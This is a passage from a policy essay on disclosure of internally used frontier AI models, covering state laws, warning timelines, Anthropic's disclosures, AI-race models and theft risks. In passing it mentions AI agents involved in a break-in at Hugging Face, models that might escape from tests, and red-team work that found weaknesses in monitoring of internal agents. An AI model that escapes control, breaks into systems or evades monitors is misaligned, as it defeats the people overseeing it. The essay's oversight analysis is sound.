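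A grid operator could benefit more from becoming a trusted partner than from any report under the state laws, because its engineers could run the model on their own software and find the flaws before an attacker did.

Outsiders know little about how to become one. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to design the framework, and they use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models it covers, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The administration met its internal deadline of 1 August. It then previewed the framework to selected technology companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

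*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that more than two dozen organisations had asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. The group, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for documents about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

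Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to the rules for choosing partners. Publishing those rules would reveal nothing about any company's model and would let a utility find out whether it qualified.

The framework may also miss models that a company keeps to itself. The government gets its 30 days before a model is released to trusted partners, so if a company plans no such release, nothing determines when the 30 days start.

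The people who test models for the government may be in a weak position to warn anyone else. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, assesses the safety of new AI models. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If its staff found that an internal model could attack power grids, the White House might know long before the states or the public did. For up to 30 days, the federal government could also be the only body outside the company with access to the model. That offers some protection against the company,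 but it would not stop a government that wanted to misuse the model itself.

### From internal use to release

Suppose a large frontier developer starts using a model internally on 10 January 2027 and releases it on 10 July. The company assesses the model's risks promptly and sends its quarterly summary to the states on 31 March, 80 days after internal use began. It publishes its transparency report on the day of release, after 181 days. If the law had also required a system card before internal use, as Stix and colleagues propose, selected officials would have had one by 10 January.

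Let *N* be the day a notice arrives, *P* the number of days its recipients need to prepare, and *H* the day of the first hostile use. The notice helps them in time only if

*N + P ≤ H*

With 60 days of preparation, the dates work out as follows.

| Notice | Arrives (*N*) | Recipients ready (*N* + 60) |
|---|---|---|
| System card before internal use | Day 0, 10 January | Day 60, 11 March |
| Confidential summary to the state | Day 80, 31 March | Day 140, 30 May |
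| Public transparency report | Day 181, 10 July | Day 241, 8 September |

Whether these dates are early enough depends on who attacks. If an employee misuses the model on day 30, or it escapes from a test that day, nobody is ready. To be ready by day 0, defenders would have needed a notice on 11 November 2026. The EU's advance notice could arrive that early, but it contains little more than an estimate of the computing used to train the model.

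If the first attacker is a customer who gets the model on release day, then *H* is 181. The state is ready 41 days early, and the public is 60 days late. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says that disclosures should "provide the government and the public with timely and accurate information". For this attack, only the government would get its information in time.

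A third attacker might wait for an open-weight model with the same abilities. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading proprietary models in December 2026. If the lag after release were the same, the attack would come on day 274, or 11 October, when even people who had relied on the public report would have been ready for 33 days. A report on release day is therefore most useful against attackers who get the ability after everyone else has read about it, and no use against those who had it first.

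The state's date in the table is also too optimistic, because state officials do not repair electricity grids. They have to pass the warning to someone who does, and that takes a further *R* days:

*N + R + P ≤ H*

If New York's office took 20 days to decide and send a summary to a city-owned utility, the utility would be ready on day 160, or 19 June. The office could take up to 41 days and the utility would still be ready by the release date. A private utility might hear nothing until day 181.

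More frequent reports would help up to a point. If companies send summaries every three months and can start using a model at any time in between, the average wait for a report is about 45 days. Monthly summaries would cut it to about 15. But if others need 60 days to prepare, even a notice sent the day a company starts using a model would not give them enough time before an attack on day 59.

Preparing faster can help as much as getting notice sooner. If the utility had an AI tool that cut its repairs from 60 days to 10, a summary that arrived on day 80 would leave it ready on day 90. Without the tool, it would need the summary by day 30 to be ready on the same date. Someone with a strong model therefore needs less warning than someone without one.

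### Two disclosures by Anthropic

The best tests of early disclosure have been voluntary. Anthropic has twice told the public what an unreleased model could do, but what it gave other people to use differed a lot between the two cases.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Before release, it published detailed benchmark results and disclosed a significant leap in the model's hacking abilities, as Charnock and colleagues note. It also gave selected defenders early access so they could look for weaknesses in their own software. The company had already used the model widely in-house late in its development, and staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive on average.

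On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results found by an internal Claude model. Lattice cryptography protects messages with geometric problems, such as finding the nearest point in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. Its designers mean it to withstand quantum computers, which could break older methods. One paper described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some kinds of lattice system, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

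The attack is a "quasi-polynomial" quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems with extra structure. Its running time grows much more slowly than an exponential but faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size *n* = 1,024, an exponential method might take 2^*n* = 2^1024 steps, and a quasi-polynomial one might take *n*^(log₂ *n*) = 1,024^10 = 2^100. These are illustrations, not the algorithm's actual running times. A theorist could call such a result an enormous advance while an engineer finds that the systems in use are still safe, because 2^100 steps is also far out of reach.

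Two outside bodies assessed the attack without needing to run Anthropic's model. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, quickly judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging keys and signing documents. It expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to cryptography that resists quantum computers. On 3 December, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets those standards, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

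### Awareness of a finding or of an ability

The lattice papers were specific enough that cryptographers knew which problems the attack solved and could compare them with the standards. Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos mostly described a general ability. Outsiders learned that the model was unusually good at hacking, but a software company could not tell from that alone which line of code to fix.

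Preparation takes much longer after a general warning than after a specific one. Suppose a utility uses 2,000 programs and an engineer needs two days to examine each. After a general warning, ten engineers would need 400 working days, more than a year and a half, to examine them all. If a company instead told the utility that its model had found a flaw in one named program, an engineer could confirm it in two days and start on the repair. The utility could shorten the general search by starting with the programs that control dangerous equipment, but it would be guessing where the flaws were.

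None of the three state laws requires a company whose internal model finds a flaw in someone else's program to tell the program's owner. The summaries concern assessments of catastrophic risk, so they are much closer to a general warning than to a report of a specific flaw. Software companies have a long-standing custom of privately reporting flaws in one another's programs, which an AI company can choose to follow.

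A specific finding has a weakness too, because it shows only what the company chose to publish. Anthropic's papers did not establish what else the same model could do to encryption. A company could publish nine harmless discoveries and withhold a dangerous one. A report on the model's general ability would at least give people a reason to ask what else it had discovered. Anyone trying to balance the company's power needs general reports to know where to look and specific findings to know what to repair.

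### Time in the two cases

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos gave people outside Anthropic some time before the model, or something like it, became widely available. It gave them no head start over anyone inside the company, because internal use had already begun. On the timeline, the announcement came after day 0 but before release.

The lattice results left more time to respond. An attacker would need a quantum computer large enough to run the algorithm and a version of it that threatened the systems in use. Getting both would take much longer than three days of assessment.

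Replacing cryptography takes much longer than assessing it, though, and an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later. If a message must stay secret for a further *S* days, the condition becomes

*N + P + S ≤ H*

If a hospital needs five years to replace its encryption and wants its patients' records to stay secret for 20 years after that, the old encryption must remain unbroken for 25 years. Even a notice about a distant threat may therefore come too late.

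### Comparable capability

Early access to Mythos let the selected defenders use the model that worried them, which no report can do. If one of these companies found and fixed a flaw in a widely used operating system, everyone who installed the next update benefited too. But a utility running specialised software that none of the companies used would have received only the warning.

The weakness of such access is that the developer decides who gets it. Anthropic could choose defenders it trusted, which is sensible if the model is dangerous in the wrong hands. But a defender that relies on the developer's permission cannot easily use the model to resist the developer, because a company that became the threat could end the access the same day.

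The lattice case suggests that people can sometimes respond without a comparable model, because checking a result is often much easier than finding it. Anthropic's proofs were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step, so the cryptographers could spend their time on the harder question of what the theorem meant for real systems. Hugging Face likewise stopped OpenAI's agents in July with help from an open model, without access to OpenAI's prototype.

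How far this reasoning extends depends on what the hidden model produces. Anyone with the right skills can check a proof or a software flaw once they see it. Military plans and persuasive messages can't be checked this way, and the people they target may not realise that a model was involved. Defenders without a comparable model would be at a much greater disadvantage against these.

Outsiders who can only check a company's results also learn of new ones after the company does. The review panel expected the lattice attack to improve, and Anthropic could use its internal model to improve it. Outside cryptographers could examine whatever the company published next, but they could not use the same model to search for new attacks, so after each disclosure they would still be behind on the unpublished results.

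### Means to act

In both cases, the people who responded already had authority over what was at risk. NIST could have changed its standards if the attack had broken them. Software owners who learned about Mythos could repair their own products. Someone who discovers a flaw in somebody else's equipment has no such authority, and a small town may have the authority but lack the engineers to use it.

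Stopping the company is much harder. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large frontier developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The violations are missing or inadequate documents, unreported incidents, false statements and breaches of the company's own framework. Using a dangerous model internally is not a listed violation. A company could therefore send a truthful summary describing a serious risk and keep using the model without penalty, as long as its own framework allowed that use.

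The utility cannot sue under the Act either, because the Act gives private parties no right to sue. It preserves remedies under other laws, so a victim might sue for negligence after an attack. Before an attack, the state would have to look for another legal basis, as California's attorney general did when he sued OpenAI.

A proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" in New York would let regulators examine model development more closely, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and perhaps limit the computing resources that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A limit on computing could slow a company that was using one hidden model to build the next, but it would not slow a small group of executives who only consulted a finished model.

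At the federal level, by contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in late September after meeting Trump. It centres on independent audits and internal controls but leaves the companies to regulate themselves, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A moral obligation may influence a company that cares about its reputation, but officials cannot enforce it if the company refuses to comply.

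On paper, Europe's AI Office can do more, but only if the AI Act covers the internal model in question.

### How a report could lead to action

The case for disclosure is that one report can prompt several parties to act. Suppose the developer in the timeline says in its 31 March summary that its internal model can find flaws in industrial control software. New York's office asks the company's required contact for official inquiries which kinds of software are affected, and sends the summary to the attorney general and a federal cybersecurity agency. The federal agency warns utilities in general terms, and by 30 May many have repaired their most dangerous systems. The attorney general asks who inside the company can use the model, and the company restricts access rather than defend its practices in court.

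No step in that sequence is guaranteed, but some have happened. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, lawsuits and state investigations followed, and the company itself asked for a stricter law. These responses came after the harm, so they are stronger evidence that information moves people to act than that they would act in time.

Scrutiny can also change how a company behaves before anyone intervenes. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Government testers in Britain and the United States examined unpublished safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies used the findings to strengthen those safeguards. Charnock and colleagues also cite research suggesting that employees perform better when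 they expect an audit. A regulator might therefore get some benefit from a summary that no other agency reads, because the company had to examine its own practices to write it.

Informing the public takes longer to have an effect, but it reaches people who can change the rules. Voters can't demand limits on internal models if they think the chatbot on their phones is the best there is. Even without technical details, a public statement that a company's internal model is far ahead of public ones would give a legislator something definite to raise in a hearing.

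### Why knowledge may not be enough

The case against relying on disclosure is that a weaker party can know exactly how weak it is and still be at a disadvantage. Suppose the same developer tells everyone on day 0 that its model can break into most industrial systems. Utilities repair what they can, but the company's model finds new flaws faster than their engineers can fix the old ones. The company breaks no reporting law by keeping the model for itself, and nobody else has anything like it, so it keeps its advantage even though everyone was warned.

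Supporters can reply that awareness creates political pressure, which can lead to both public investment in defensive AI and new powers to intervene. The present laws came about this way. But the process is slow. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it. In the hypothetical calculation by Stix and colleagues, a company that uses an internal model for its research triples its algorithmic efficiency relative to an initially equal rival each year. Over a year and a half, it would become about 5.2 times (3^1.5) as efficient as the rival.

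The objection is weaker for threats that defenders can remove by themselves. A bank that learns of a flaw in its own software can fix it without a new law, however capable the attacker's model is. Cryptographers could judge the lattice attack without having a model as capable as the one that found it. The objection is much stronger when the only real remedy is to take the model away from the people using it or to give somebody else an equally good one. In that situation, a report on day 0 is useful only if its readers already have the authority to restrict the model or a comparable model of their own.

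## Could disclosure speed up the race or help thieves?

Rival companies and governments could use a report about an unreleased model to protect themselves. They could also drop safety tests to catch up, or try to steal the model.

### Why falling behind might make people reckless

Suppose a company plans to spend three months testing a new model for dangerous behaviour, and in the second week it learns that a competitor's internal model is well ahead. Its managers may skip the remaining tests to catch up. Governments could reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival.

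*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some experimental support. In the experiment, 338 people played a race game in pairs. Each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. Players who were behind tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. If an opponent chose unsafe development in one round, a player's odds of choosing it in the next were about 1.8 times as high.

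These patterns come from exploratory analyses, which makes them weaker evidence. The data did not support the predictions the researchers registered in advance, which were about the size of the risk and players' general attitudes to risk. The experiment also didn't vary what players knew about each other, so it can't show whether secrecy would have made them more careful.

Reports on safety practices could also affect competitors, for better or worse. Charnock and colleagues note that a company might point to a competitor's weaker rules to argue that its own are good enough, but they also expect some companies to improve their practices when a competitor publishes better ones.

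### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry about information mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

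A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill usually matters more than cutting corners.

The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own safety level. With two teams, the winner's safety level, which cannot exceed 1, depends on what they know:

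- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, *s* = µ / 2*e*.
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, *s* = *x* / (*e* + 1).
- If both teams know both capabilities, which differ by Δ, *s* = Δ / *e*.

With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the table gives the chance of disaster when a leading team with a capability of 1.5 faces a strong rival, when it faces a weak one, and on average over all possible pairs of teams.

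| What the teams know | Rival's capability is 1.2 | Rival's capability is 0.3 | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 0% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability, say 1.5 out of a possible 2, is probably ahead and can be fairly careful. If it learns that its rival has 1.2, the rival could overtake it by skipping precautions, so it cuts its own precautions until the rival can no longer do so. If it learns that the rival has only 0.3, it can take every precaution and still win.

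With these numbers, a leader who learns the rival's capability becomes less careful if the rival has more than half the leader's capability, which happens half the time, and more careful otherwise. Average safety falls because safety can't go above 1, so the extra care when leads are very large doesn't make up for the reduced care when they are small.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams know more. That is true compared with complete ignorance, but making private knowledge public doesn't always add risk. In their model, with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the average chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both know everything. In 2013, they could argue that nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Companies now test their own models constantly, so complete ignorance is no longer an option, and a disclosure law can only change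 how much they know about each other.

### When luck matters

The leader always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states choose between safety and speed as before, but a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

*P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))*

The number *m* is the race's "decisiveness", or how reliably a small lead brings victory. Suppose two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52% if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 88% if *m* is 20. A state is tempted to cut safety only when doing so greatly improves its chance of winning.

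In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above about 6, and safer below that. If both states know they are close and the race is decisive, each has a strong reason to drop precautions. In a less decisive race that temptation fades quickly, while a state that knows only that its own capability is low may keep taking risks.

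The two models differ mainly in whether the leader is certain to win. As *m* grows without limit, the later model reproduces the earlier one's results. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine what happens if the loser's tests can cause a disaster, which Armstrong and colleagues rule out. That possibility makes the race more dangerous, because each state bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. It's also the more realistic assumption, since a trailing company's AI model can escape from a test as easily as a leader's.

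Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with two Cold War examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of factories "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States could not check the claim, believed it was far behind, and rushed to build missiles of its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable information might have prevented the rush. In the case of Sputnik, however, information sped up the race. When the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite in October 1957, the Americans saw that they were slightly behind, sped up their own programme, and launched a satellite four months later.

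These cases show that both effects can happen, but not how often. The missile case also fits the theory imperfectly, because the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after learning it was ahead.

Today's AI race has some of the features that make public information dangerous in the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology builds on an existing one and progress is predictable. Kaplan writes that researchers can forecast an AI system's strength from measurements of its early training, and the leading companies are close together. But the companies already learn much about each other from released systems, so a report would change their beliefs less than a switch from private to public information does in the model.

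Neither model includes the danger that the winner might overpower everyone else. A race counts as safe if the winner's technology works, whatever the winner does with it. At an enmity of 1, the races listed at "0%" in the table therefore still include outcomes that the losing team considers as bad as a disaster.

### How secrecy can cause conflict

Political scientists have long argued that secrecy about strength is dangerous. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because war destroys things both sides value, both should prefer a settlement that reflects who would probably win. They may fail to reach one partly because each has private information about its own strength.

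Suppose two governments dispute something worth $100 billion, and a conflict would cost each $10 billion. The first thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, so it will not settle for less than $80 billion. The second thinks it has a 50% chance and wants at least $40 billion. Together they demand $120 billion, so no settlement satisfies both. If they agreed that the odds were even, each would accept $40 billion, leaving $20 billion to bargain over.

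Rival governments can't just tell each other how strong they are, because each has reasons to mislead. A government may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it to protect a surprise attack, so the other side discounts announcements that would be just as easy to make if they were false. Fearon gives the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 as an example. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty.

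A company might likewise exaggerate an unreleased AI model's abilities to discourage competitors, or play them down to avoid attention from regulators. A government that relied on such statements could badly misjudge a rival's strength. Fearon's argument therefore supports reports checked by an outside evaluator much more than it supports announcements.

Even a perfectly accurate report would not remove Fearon's other main cause of war, which is that states can't always commit to keeping a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes this as the greater danger as one country approaches superintelligence. The leading country might promise not to exploit its future power, but nobody could hold it to that promise. A weaker country might therefore attack while it still could, and a report on the leader's progress would show it how little time it had.

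### When inspection exposes too much

Checking a report can itself be dangerous. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that under a deal to limit weapons, inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their government would gain by using what it learned to attack or out-arm the other side. If catching cheating takes more access than the inspected state can safely give, no deal is possible.

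They use Iraq as an example. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

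The severity of the problem depends on which other secrets inspectors would see while checking a disclosure. Coe and Vaynman call these "colocated" secrets. Outsiders can see data centres from a distance, as they can warships, but training methods are much harder to check because the evidence is often the secret itself.

The reasons a company is improving quickly may reveal a great deal about how to build a better model, while a test of whether agents can evade monitoring reveals little. Two METR investigations show the difference. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on rogue agents, METR stated that redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. In METR's later study of Anthropic's research speed, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they hid.

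The comparison with arms control is limited because an inspector from a rival state may help to attack the inspected country, whereas a domestic regulator does not sell a competing model. Reporting to a domestic regulator is therefore less risky, as long as it can keep the reports secure. The risk returns when a company has to report to a foreign government, or when two rival countries want to check each other's AI programmes.

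A company can publish some measurements of a model's strength without revealing how it built the model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to compress text before later training. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply. Disclosure here is meant to slow the race, a possibility that both race models leave out because they don't allow for agreements. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a limit and still make its model much more capable.

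### What a rival or a thief could use

Theft is a serious concern with or without disclosure. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events across all its games, in which people acted out an AI race. Players who had neglected security often found out only near the end that a rival had taken their work. The games show what players expected rivals to do, which is weaker evidence than a count of real thefts.

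The items a company might report differ a lot in how much they would help.

| Item | Use to a rival | Use to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| That a model exists | Little, unless it shows that a new approach works | Little; it confirms there is something to steal |
| Broad level of capability | Shows how far behind the rival is, but not how to catch up | Helps in choosing which company to target |
| Compute allocation | Shows which research the company is betting on | Little |
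| Training methods | The rival could copy them | Could make stealing the weights unnecessary |
| Details of security and monitoring | Little | Shows where to break in and how to avoid detection |

People outside the company mostly need the items at the top of the table. A grid operator doesn't need the training recipe or the layout of the company's network. A company can often disclose its general approach even to safety measures. Charnock and colleagues distinguish methods for shaping a model's behaviour, which seldom reveal a weakness, from specific monitoring tools, which a thief or a misaligned model could learn to evade.

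Disclosing a company's broad level of capability raises the danger in a close, decisive race because it can make rivals fear falling behind. Leaving out technical details protects against theft and copying, but it does not reduce that fear.

It is harder to say whether disclosing compute allocation is safe, because the same figures would help both competitors and outsiders who want to judge how quickly a company is automating its research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* nevertheless includes figures on how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic published them voluntarily, so it evidently doesn't consider every version of such figures too sensitive, though it could choose the version that reveals the least.

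Warnings can also expose the people they are meant to protect. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that studying how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A report listing the weakest substations in a power grid would help an attacker as much as the grid's operator.

### What delay, aggregation and confidentiality take away

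Delaying disclosure protects a company because the information is less useful to competitors by the time they get it. Suppose a company starts using a model internally on day 0 and announces it 90 days later. A competitor three months behind may have a similar model by then, so it learns little from the announcement. A grid operator that needs 60 days to prepare would be ready on day 150, in time for a release on day 181 but too late for any earlier misuse by the company's own staff. Delay therefore reduces outsiders' awareness most when the developer itself is the threat.

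Publishing only aggregate figures can hide a company's lead from the public while revealing it to the competitor most likely to race. Suppose company A's best internal model scores 180 on some index, company B's scores 150, and a regulator publishes only the average, 165. Company B knows its own score, so it can work out A's (2 × 165 − 150 = 180). The public can't tell whether one company is ahead or both score 165.

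Publishing the highest score without the company's name would serve the public better. A grid operator would learn that a model scoring 180 exists, and that is enough reason to start checking software. Competitors could probably still guess whose model it is, because there are only a few leading companies. Publishing a broad range instead of an exact score would reveal less. A company that learned only that some rival scored between 150 and 200 couldn't tell whether it was far behind or almost level. But the grid operator would also get a vaguer warning.

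Confidential filing does the most to keep competitors from learning about each other, but it also keeps the most from everyone else. It also puts several companies' secrets in one government office, where a single break-in could expose them all. Officials can reduce that risk by reading the most sensitive material on the company's premises instead of collecting copies. Illinois will let companies require their auditors to do the same.

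A company could announce a model's broad dangers immediately, file its compute allocation confidentially, and show its security arrangements only to inspectors. The public would lose little by not seeing the security arrangements. It would lose more by not seeing the compute figures, because it would have to trust officials to notice and announce when a company was pulling ahead of the others.
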